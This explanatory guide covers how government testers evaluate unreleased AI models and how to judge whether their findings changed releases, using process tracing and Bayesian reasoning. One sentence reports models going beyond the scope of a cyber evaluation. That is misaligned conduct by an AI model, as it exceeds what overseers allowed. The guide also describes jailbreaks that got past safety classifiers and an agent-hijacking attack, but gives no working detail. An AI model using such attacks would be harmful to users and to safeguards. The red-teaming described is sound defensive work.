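# How to judge whether confidential government testing changed an AI model's release

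## Government testing of unreleased AI models, and what is kept secret

Since 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States have each run a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before the developer releases them. Developers take part voluntarily. The testers look mainly for capabilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against such misuse. They report the results to the developer and to other parts of government, but most results are not made public. The developer decides whether to release the model. Anyone judging whether a test changed that decision therefore has to rely on the developer and the government, which both know more than they publish and may both have reasons to describe the testing as useful.

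The *government testers* are mainly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Pre-release testing* means testing a model, or its safeguards, before the developer makes the model available. A *safeguard* is a measure that limits misuse. It can be a refusal trained into the model, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and blocks some of them), or a restriction on who gets access. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. A *finding* is one result that the testers pass to the developer, such as a working jailbreak or a measurement of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems.

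### Two institutes, several names

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It needs developers' consent for early access to models, and no statute lets it hold a model back.

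The American body has had three names. The Commerce Department created it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The centre went on testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted, although many had expected a turn from safety towards faster development. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and by late October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*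 (2026) was describing it as "recently renamed". Nearly all the documents that matter for judging its influence use the older name CAISI, but a search for records has to cover all three names.

Its leadership has changed even faster. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was director for four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official who speaks today about a test from the spring may not have been in charge of it.

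### What the developers agreed to

CAISI's predecessor announced the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

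The fullest public account of the terms is NIST's announcement that day, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, provide for joint research, and support testing in classified environments. NIST listed "driving voluntary product improvements" among their purposes, which is the closest the announcement comes to discussing influence on the models. It mentions no minimum period of access, no duty to act on or respond to findings, and no duty for either side to publish. The agreements are thus meant to encourage developers to change models in response to CAISI's work, but developers remain free not to.

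### One test, from access to report

A test begins when the developer gives testers access to a model. According to NIST, developers often provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a test of that skill even if it is capable, so testers measuring the skill need a version that does not refuse. Testers checking whether the safeguards hold need the model with the same protections customers will encounter. If a version with reduced or removed safeguards proves very good at attacking networks, the developer might add a new safeguard or narrow the release. If a jailbreak works on the finished product, the natural response is to fix the weakness. Results from a version with reduced or removed safeguards do not, on their own, show what the public could have done with the released model.

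The testers then run their evaluations. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and its page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. One of its newer tests is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, since the same procedure may serve a harmless or a harmful end. When Scale tested about 30 models, the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, which is a measure of capability. FedScoop reported that models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. This points to a weakness in the safeguards.

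DualChem also illustrates one defensible reason for keeping test questions secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so a test stays useful only if its questions are not circulated. That reason does not by itself justify withholding the date of a test or the fact that a developer fixed something afterwards.

The best guide to what a finished report contains is CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download and run the model, so CAISI could examine it without confidential access. The summary in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its general and cyber capabilities with those of named American models. It also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards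 did, though the model seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The developer released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI completed the assessment on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July. A confidential report on an unreleased American model may well cover similar topics, but it would not be published, and the developer would be one of its readers.

The other readers work in government. Evaluators from several agencies may take part in a test, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. The developer decides what to do with the findings and can repair a safeguard, restrict access, postpone the launch or release the model as planned. If it mentions the testing publicly, it usually does so in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at launch.

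### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In the summer of 2026 the United States added a second channel of review. It was a response to alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder, and press summaries have described some of its terms imprecisely.

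Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three departments 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA (National Security Agency) decides which models receive that designation. The three departments were the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, among others, but the text does not mention CAISI. The benchmark does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI also tests for.

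Participation is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies and may then give the government access for up to 30 days, so a developer that offers only three days is still within the framework. Under the order, this period comes before the model is released to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get it ahead of everyone else. Many accounts suggest a later period. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, for example, placed the review up to 30 days before a model's "wider release". Mythos went to such partners in April and reached the public, with additional guardrails, in June. Had the framework existed then, its review would have ended before the April release, about two months before the public launch.

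Section 3 also places confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on government access, and the departments share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer could in principle submit a model and never see the full assessment, and any findings it didn't see could not have prompted it to fix anything.

Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* accordingly describes the arrangement as an "early look". In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, questioned whether it would change developers' conduct at all. They noted that an earlier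 draft had allowed 90 days and that the five leading developers already had agreements with CAISI, and they saw the arrangement as mostly an extension of existing practice to more agencies. That is a fair reading of the access provisions, but the extension matters for anyone tracing influence, because from August 2026 "government testing" could mean CAISI's evaluations, the new cyber review or both.

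### Less in public view

The US government has also reduced what it discloses about this work, starting before the order. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that by 11 May, six days after announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. The link led first to an error message and later to CAISI's home page. The department gave no reason. The agreements seem to have remained in place, since CSIS still counted all three companies among the signatories in June.

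In a second, larger step, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's account of the story. CAISI was to continue testing internally. No official has published the instruction, and its exact scope is unknown, but a White House spokeswoman who answered the Journal did not deny it and spoke only of a "whole-of-government effort". The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked in a letter of 26 June for publication to continue. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later, so either the pause was short or it never covered foreign models already on the market. One assessment of a Chinese model is not evidence that CAISI resumed reporting on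 unreleased American models, which are the ones that matter here.

The new framework has also stayed closed. A White House official announced on 3 August that it was final but did not give the metrics or say how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still not public on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

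### Testers without a veto, in a state with other powers

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can block a release, and the June order doesn't give that power to the agencies in the new framework. But Section 5(a) of the order preserves any authority that other laws give federal departments. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also administers export controls. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, in June 2026 the government allowed only citizens to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5. Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

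These powers mean that a developer's response to voluntary testing may not be entirely voluntary. A developer that receives an unwelcome finding knows that other agencies may hear of it, and that some of them can seriously damage its business. It may fix the flaw because the finding convinced its engineers, or because its lawyers fear what those agencies might do. The test contributed in both cases, but in the second much of the pressure came from outside the testing body. An export restriction, by contrast, is a legal act by the state, and it counts as an effect of testing only if a test result led to it.

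### What an outsider can see

Normally an outsider can establish that a test took place and, with luck, read one sentence about how it went.

| Stage | What an outsider can normally learn | What normally stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Access | That the developer has an agreement, and often that the testers had this model | The date of the handover, the version, the state of its safeguards |
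| Testing | The broad subject, such as cyber or biological risk | The tasks, the scores, the time spent |
| Findings | Sometimes one sentence in the system card | Each finding, its date, and whether the developer already knew of the problem |
| Response | The safeguards and release date of the finished product | The developer's reply, its reasons, and any advice it turned down |

In May 2026 NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models "that remain unreleased". In the announcement, NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before release, name any of the models or explain why some were still unreleased. A developer may hold a model back because of a government finding, but also because the model is unfinished, costs too much to run or will soon be replaced by a better one.

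## Stating exactly what the testing is supposed to have changed

After Anthropic released its model Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, the Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute was still working with companies, including Anthropic, "to make models safer", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* similarly gives helping leading developers strengthen the security of their systems as one of two aims. Neither statement can be proved wrong, because neither names a change to any model. "Safer" may also mean safer than last year's model or safer than the same model would have been without the institute, and only the second would be a claim about the institute's influence.

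A falsifiable claim about what testing changed names the tester, the version of the model, the change, the date by which the developer made it, and what the developer would have done otherwise. For example, one could claim that UK AISI found configuration flaws in OpenAI's safeguards, that OpenAI fixed them before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and that OpenAI's own testing would have missed them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) confirms that UK AISI found ways to get malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and that OpenAI changed its product configuration in response. But OpenAI did not say when it made those changes. It also ran more than 5,000 hours of other safeguard testing, and did not disclose whether that testing had found the same flaws or was likely to.

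### The outcomes a claim can name

| Outcome | What the claim asserts |
|---|---|
| Release cancelled | The developer would have released the model, and because of the testing it did not |
| Release delayed | The launch came a stated number of days later than it otherwise would have |
| Access restricted | More people, or different people, would otherwise have had the model at launch |
| Safeguard changed | A named safeguard differed at launch from what it would have been |
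| Disclosure changed | The developer published something it would have left out, or the reverse |
| No change | The developer would have released the same product to the same users on the same day |

Delays and restrictions can also run in the opposite direction, since a reassuring result may bring a launch forward or widen access.

A claim that testing cancelled a release needs a date, because a cancellation can later look like a delay. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the closest public case to a cancelled release, Anthropic's decision in April to keep Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic made that decision on its own judgement, and in June it released a model of similar ability, Fable 5, to the public.

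OpenAI both delayed and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that, at the US government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the general public got the model on 9 July. The delay was 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone on 26 June, but OpenAI has not published its planned date.

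Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest statement that testing changed a safeguard. Government testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguard system rather than just blocking that attack. It said the testers found flaws both before and after deployment, but did not specify when they found this one. The case therefore supports a claim about Anthropic's safeguards, but not yet one about a particular release.

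Testing can also change what a developer discloses, which is easy to overlook. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test in a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI published an account of this, probably because the institute had notified it, even if the notice changed nothing in a model.

Fable 5 shows why finding a flaw should not be counted as changing a release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), UK AISI received the final launch version of the model's cyber safeguards and within a few hours developed a jailbreak that worked on single requests about subjects such as exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked across several steps of a longer task. Anthropic launched the model while testing continued, and nothing in the system card indicates a change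 before launch. Anthropic planned to keep improving the safeguards with the institute, so the evidence supports at most a claim of no change by launch.

### Four routes of influence

**A finding leads to a fix.** In July 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent and, about half the time, could take over the systems the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out these attacks on the released system, so the case is good evidence that findings lead to fixes, but it doesn't show that testing changed a release. The evidence for this route is a dated report from the testers, a later change that matches the reported flaw, and often a retest in which the attack fails. The match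 matters most because a developer might tighten its safeguards in the same week for many reasons but is unlikely to repair one obscure weakness by coincidence.

**A clean result gives the developer confidence to release.** Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic said that testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking its new models without finding a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). The system card adds that external testers' results feed into launch decisions. This kind of influence doesn't change the product, but there might be a decision memo that cites the result, or a launch earlier or wider than the developer had planned. A public statement that the testers found nothing serious is weak evidence of influence, because the developer could say the same if it had already decided to launch. A rule written before the test, such as "we launch only if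 the testers fail to do this within ten days", would be much better evidence, because it would commit the developer to a different decision after a bad result. Whether a result is clean also depends on what counts as a failure. For example, UK AISI's partial success against Fable 5 doesn't count if only universal jailbreaks do.

**The developer prepares because it expects a test.** This *anticipation effect* can occur even if the testers find nothing. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. The company presented this as part of making a highly capable model safe to release and did not mention government testing as a motive. Expected testing might have contributed, but the staffing figures alone cannot show it. Better evidence would date from before the testers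 got access, such as a planning document that refers to the coming test or internal trials copied from the testers' known methods. The preparation would also appear in models that the government was expected to test but never did.

**Testing gives officials an occasion to make a political request.** CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6 while the release was limited, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. But Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC the approval process involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, so some findings may have led to fixes during the process. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributed the original request to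 cybersecurity concerns like those behind the export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

The signs of a political request are letters, calls from officials outside the testing body, and conditions that no test result explains. It may end with an approval, whereas a technical process would end with a successful retest. The two are now harder to tell apart because CAISI's staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One can tell them apart by asking whether officials would have made the same request without results from government testers. With Fable 5, officials went further than a request without such results, imposing export controls on 12 June after researchers at Amazon reported that they had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over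 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Someone who saw only the new classifier and CAISI's involvement might credit CAISI with discovering the technique. Amazon's report was the *rival cause*, meaning something other than government testing that could explain the same change.

### The release nobody saw

Statisticians express "would have done otherwise" with potential outcomes. For a given release, let Y(1) be what the developer does if government testers test the model, and Y(0) what it does if they don't. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as a late safeguard change, each equals 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *counterfactual influence* of the testing is Y(1) − Y(0). If the test took place, Y(1) is in principle on record, but no document, public or classified, records Y(0), because the untested release never happened.

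In the *baseline*, Y(0), the government doesn't test the model, but the developer's own staff, its paid contractors and outside researchers still look for flaws. Evidence about what they would have found has to come from internal test logs, release plans written before the government's results arrived, or comparable releases.

The anticipation effect requires a second variable, so Y(e, t) depends on whether the developer expects a test (e) and whether the test happens (t). Suppose a developer adds a classifier because it expects a test, and the testers then find nothing. If Y is 1 when the release has the classifier and 0 when it doesn't, then Y(1, 1) and Y(1, 0) are both 1, while Y(0, 0) is 0. The testing programme led the developer to add the classifier, even though the test itself had no effect on it. Comparing this release with an untested one that the developer had also expected to be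 tested would miss this effect, since both would have the classifier.

### Flaws the developer would have found anyway

Many flaws would eventually have been found without the testing, so a yes-or-no answer about whether it changed the outcome depends on the date chosen. It is better to count how many days earlier the flaw was fixed. Suppose a developer fixes a government finding on 20 May, launches on 1 June, and would otherwise have found and fixed the flaw itself on 11 June. The testing brought the fix forward by 22 days, and the public would have had the flawed product for 10 of them. If the developer would have fixed the flaw on 28 May anyway, the testing brought the fix forward by eight days but did not change the launched product. The statement "government testers found a flaw before release, and we fixed it" is true in both cases.

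A different problem arises when two testers find the same flaw at the same time. Before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. UK AISI was also finding flaws in the product. Suppose one of the researchers and the institute reported the same weakness on the same day, and either report was enough to get it fixed. The fix would have happened without the institute's report, so the institute's counterfactual influence is zero. By the same reasoning, so is the researcher's, even though the flaw would have remained if neither had reported it.

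The arithmetic is right, but it settles only a narrow question. Outside testing caused this fix, but government testing did not, if "caused" means the fix would not have happened without it. An official can still fairly say that the institute's report would have been enough on its own. One can also judge the test by what people could have known beforehand. If the private researcher had an 80% chance of catching the flaw before launch, the institute's work raised the chance of a fix by 20 percentage points, even though it turned out not to be needed.

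### How likely it is that the test was necessary

When the government tested a release and the developer then changed it, we want to know the probability that the change would not have happened without the test. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined this in 1999 as the *probability of necessity*, written P(Y(0) = 0 | tested, changed). In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), Tian and Pearl worked out how precisely ordinary frequencies can determine it.

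Let *a* be the share of tested releases that get a late safeguard change, and *b* the share among comparable untested releases. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

- lower limit: (*a* − *b*) / *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*
- upper limit: the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*, divided by *a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of tested releases and 25% of untested ones get a late change. The lower limit is then (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40 = 0.375, and the upper limit is 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.

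Suppose 100 releases were tested and 40 of them changed, and the untested group suggests that 25 would have changed without any government test. If those 25 are all among the 40, testing caused the other 15, or 37.5% of the changes. But testing may also have prevented changes. In the extreme case, it prevented all 25 and caused all 40, which would produce the same frequencies. If testing never prevents a change, the probability that it caused a given change is exactly 0.375.

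The assumption of "no prevention" is often reasonable in medicine, because few people avoid a disease through exposure to its cause. It is weaker for government testing, because a developer planning to tighten a classifier may drop the plan when testers fail to break the existing one. Anyone who believes that clean results influence releases therefore cannot simply assume that testing never prevents a change.

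Tian and Pearl also discuss a rule of thumb from the courts, which have often held an exposure responsible for a harm if it more than doubles the rate of that harm. When the rate exactly doubles, the lower limit is one half, so any larger increase satisfies "more probable than not". In the invented example, the tested rate is only 1.6 times the untested one. If 25% of untested releases change, more than 50% of tested releases would have to change for the comparison alone to meet that standard.

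All this holds only if the tested and untested releases are alike, and they probably are not. Government testers concentrate on the most capable models, which developers also examine most closely themselves. If the tested releases would have changed 35% of the time anyway, and testing never prevents a change, the probability of necessity falls from 0.375 to (0.40 − 0.35) / 0.40 = 0.125. There are too few comparable untested releases to estimate that baseline well.

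Further information about the releases can narrow the limits. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived tighter bounds from measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose the 100 tested releases include 50 major models, of which 35 changed, and 50 minor updates, of which five changed. Suppose also that comparable untested releases change 30% of the time for major models and 20% for minor updates. The overall rates are still 40% for tested releases and 25% for untested ones. But about 15 of the major models would have changed anyway, so testing accounts for at least 20 of their 35 changes. That is half of all 40 changes, so the lower limit rises from 0.375 to 0.5. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows the range using partial knowledge of which factors affect which.

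The result describes a group of similar releases. If the developer's internal log for one release shows that its staff had already reported the flaw, the log is better evidence about that release.

### Counting the flaws that only the government found

An investigator who has both sides' lists of flaws can estimate the baseline more directly. Suppose government testers find 12 flaws in a model, the developer finds 30, and eight appear on both lists. Only four of the government's findings are new to the developer, so four is a better measure of the government's contribution than 12.

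The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws exist. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many turn up in a second catch. Here the sample is the 12 flaws the government testers found. The developer had found eight of them, or two-thirds. If the developer's 30 flaws are also two-thirds of all the flaws, the total is 12 × 30 / 8 = 45. The developer alone would then have missed about 15. The government testers found four of those, leaving about 11 that neither group found.

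The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, both searches find the obvious flaws and miss the difficult ones, so the overlap makes the developer's search look more thorough than it was. If the model also had 20 flaws that neither side could have found, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 45, but the true total would be 65. The developer would have missed 35 of them, more than half.

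*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tested how well ten AI models could find 95 known vulnerabilities, shows how this happens in software. One search by each of the four leading models found an expected 68 in total, slightly more than the 65 that the best single model found in four searches, so using different searchers does add something. All the runs of all the models together found only 85 of the 95. Repeating a search with the same model also helped, with four passes finding roughly 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities than one. A developer might therefore have found some of the government's four "new" flaws by running its own tests again.

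Cooperation between the developer and the testers can instead bias the estimate upward. Anthropic gave trusted government testers its list of documented vulnerabilities to help them choose where to look. Testers who skip the flaws on such a list will report few that the developer already knows, and the small overlap will make the estimated total too high. The count also gives every flaw equal weight. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI and let it see the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors, and the institute found some failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach. Four new flaws like these may matter less to the safety of a release than one that anybody could find by accident.

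## Deciding how much a piece of evidence should count

An outsider can rarely compare the developer's list of flaws with the government's, or find enough similar releases to calculate rates. Usually the only evidence is a few clues about one release, such as a line in a system card, an official's remark or a postponed launch. Social scientists who study single events face the same difficulty. They use *process tracing*, which means collecting evidence from within one case and asking how well each rival explanation accounts for it. Evaluators use it too, and BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, presents it as a way to judge whether an intervention contributed to a change.

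### Four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of a causal explanation, which differ in how much an investigator learns from a pass and from a failure. Andrew Bennett of Georgetown University later developed the scheme.

A *straw in the wind* is evidence that slightly favours one explanation. For example, a system card that thanks UK AISI for its help fits the claim that the institute's testing changed the model, but a developer might print the same thanks after a test that changed nothing.

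A claim must pass a *hoop test* to remain credible, though passing does not prove it. For example, a government finding can have led a developer to change a safeguard only if the finding reached the developer before it decided on the change. If an engineering ticket shows that the developer approved a new classifier on 3 May, but the testers first reported their jailbreak on 10 May, their report did not prompt the classifier. If the report came first, the claim would remain credible, but the developer might already have been working on the same weakness.

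Finding a *smoking gun* strongly supports the claim, but not finding one weakens it only slightly. An example would be an internal message, written at the time, in which a release manager moves the launch from 1 to 8 June because government testers broke a safeguard that the company's own team had approved. Most launches that testing delayed will leave no such message in public.

A *doubly decisive* test supports one explanation and rules out the others. The developer's complete release file could provide one if it held the plan from before the government's results arrived, a log of every flaw the staff had found, and the reasons for the final decision. If the staff's log lacks the flaw and the file lists the government's report as the reason for the fix, there is little doubt that the government's testing led to the fix. If the staff had reported the flaw a week before the government did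 and had already scheduled a fix, that claim is almost certainly wrong. An auditor with legal powers might get the file, but an outsider almost never will.

Bennett once called passing a hoop test "necessary" and passing a smoking-gun test "sufficient". Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdrew those words as misleading, because an investigator can never be completely certain that an explanation is true or false. A failed test may also mean that some assumption about the evidence was wrong. In the classifier example, the testers may have phoned an engineer on 1 May, nine days before sending their written report. The order of events is a hoop test only for a fix made in response to a finding, since a developer preparing for an expected test acts before any finding exists.

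### From tests to likelihood ratios

Each test depends on how likely the evidence is if the influence was real, and how likely the evidence is if it was not. The *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 10 favours the claim strongly, and a ratio of 1 does not change the judgement. In the supplement to *Mixing Methods* (2015), Humphreys and Jacobs translate the older vocabulary of hoop and smoking-gun tests into these terms. Real evidence only approximates a perfect hoop test, in which the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true, or a perfect smoking-gun test, in which it cannot appear if the claim is false.

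The table uses invented numbers and starts each time from a probability of 0.30 that the influence was real.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of it if the influence was real | Chance of it if not | New probability if the evidence is there | New probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The system card thanks the testers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Hoop | The finding arrived before the decision | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
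| Smoking gun | A message from the time gives the finding as the reason | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Doubly decisive | The full release file credits a flaw that only the government found | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) consider the four names unnecessary because evidence differs in degree, not type. They are right about the arithmetic, but the names are still a convenient reminder to ask, before looking at the evidence, whether a pass or a failure would be the informative result.

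Evidence can also fit a claim and still count against it. Suppose a developer tightens a safeguard after a government test, but on all its models, including several the government never tested. That might happen in 30% of cases where the test caused the change and in 60% of cases where the developer's own programme did. The ratio is one half, so the probability that the test caused the change falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

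### A worked case

Suppose the claim is that a government finding led a developer to change a safeguard before launch, and that the developer would otherwise have launched without the change. Before looking at any statements, an investigator gives this a probability of 0.30. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new value:

new probability = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

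Here *p* is the starting probability, *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence if testing changed the release, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if testing did not. For example, suppose testing changed 300 of 1,000 releases like this one and made no difference to the other 700.

An official now says, in general terms, that government testing made the model safer. Suppose officials say this in 90% of the cases where it is true and in 70% of the cases where it is not, since they have a programme to defend either way. They would then say it about 270 of the 300 releases where it is true and 490 of the 700 where it is not. The claim would be true in 270 of those 760 cases, so the official's statement raises the probability only from 0.30 to about 0.36.

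Next the developer publishes a specific account of what the testers found on 4 May. The developer admits that its own tests had missed the flaw and says that the repair delayed the launch by a week. Such an admission is embarrassing, and the testers could contradict a false one. Suppose developers publish an account like this in 20% of real cases and 2% of the others. That leaves 54 of the 270 real cases and about 10 of the 490 others, so the probability rises to about 0.85.

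The same calculation is shorter in odds, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The starting odds are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 9/7 for the official's statement and by 10 for the developer's account gives about 5.5 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.85.

The 2% is the most doubtful of these inputs. If developers published such accounts in 10% of the cases where testing had made no difference, perhaps to please the government, the final probability would be 0.52. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original ratios, starting at 0.10 gives 0.59, and starting at 0.50 gives 0.93.

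The starting probability matters most for rare outcomes. Humphreys and Jacobs point out that if nearly everyone in a group is innocent, most of those seen holding a smoking gun will be innocent too. Suppose an investigator gave the claim that testing had cancelled a release a starting probability of 0.02. An account with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it only to 0.17.

The rule can also test other people's confidence, by showing how strong they must think the evidence is. Bennett calculates that someone who moves from 40% to 95% must think the evidence is just over 28 times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false. Anyone who moves from 0.30 to 0.95 here needs a ratio of about 44. If that person cannot explain why the evidence would be so rare without the influence, 0.95 is too high.

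Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the weight of evidence on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, the level they suggest for decisive evidence. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people cannot reliably judge differences smaller than about one decibel. The official's general statement is worth 1.1 decibels, barely above that limit. The developer's account is worth 10, which is substantial but well short of decisive.

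### Naming the rivals

If the testing did not influence the release, the change could have several other explanations. The developer's own staff may have found the flaw, a competitor may have reported it, or a minister may have demanded a change for political reasons. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise against simply comparing a claim with its negation. An investigator should list the rival explanations and estimate how probable the evidence is under each.

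Their example is a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy for the wealthy. Inequality was already a prominent issue in that year's presidential race, and the right-wing opposition's candidate blamed it on the governing coalition. The president responded by linking the subsidy to inequality and publicly challenging the opposition to support the reform. Fairfield had argued that this appeal made the opposition give in. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered the measure in several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages consensus. But the system had been the same in the earlier years, so the two researchers judged the evidence about 1,000 times as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under this rival. They judged the same evidence only about twice as probable under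 her explanation as under another rival, that the subsidy had become less valuable to the right's supporters.

Similarly, CAISI's testing of the new classifier for Anthropic's Fable 5 counts somewhat against the idea that Anthropic developed the classifier without any contact with the government. It doesn't count against Amazon's report as the cause, since CAISI could have tested the classifier whether or not the report led Anthropic to develop it.

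In the worked case, the 2% is an average over such rival explanations. Suppose the 0.70 consists of 0.50 for the developer's own tests and 0.20 for political pressure. Suppose also that a developer would publish the embarrassing account in 1% of cases where its own tests had found the flaw, and in 4.5% of cases where it had yielded to pressure and wanted to give a technical reason. The weighted average is then 2%. Against political pressure alone, the ratio is 20 / 4.5, or about 4.4 instead of 10. An investigator who has already ruled out the developer's own tests should use 4.4.

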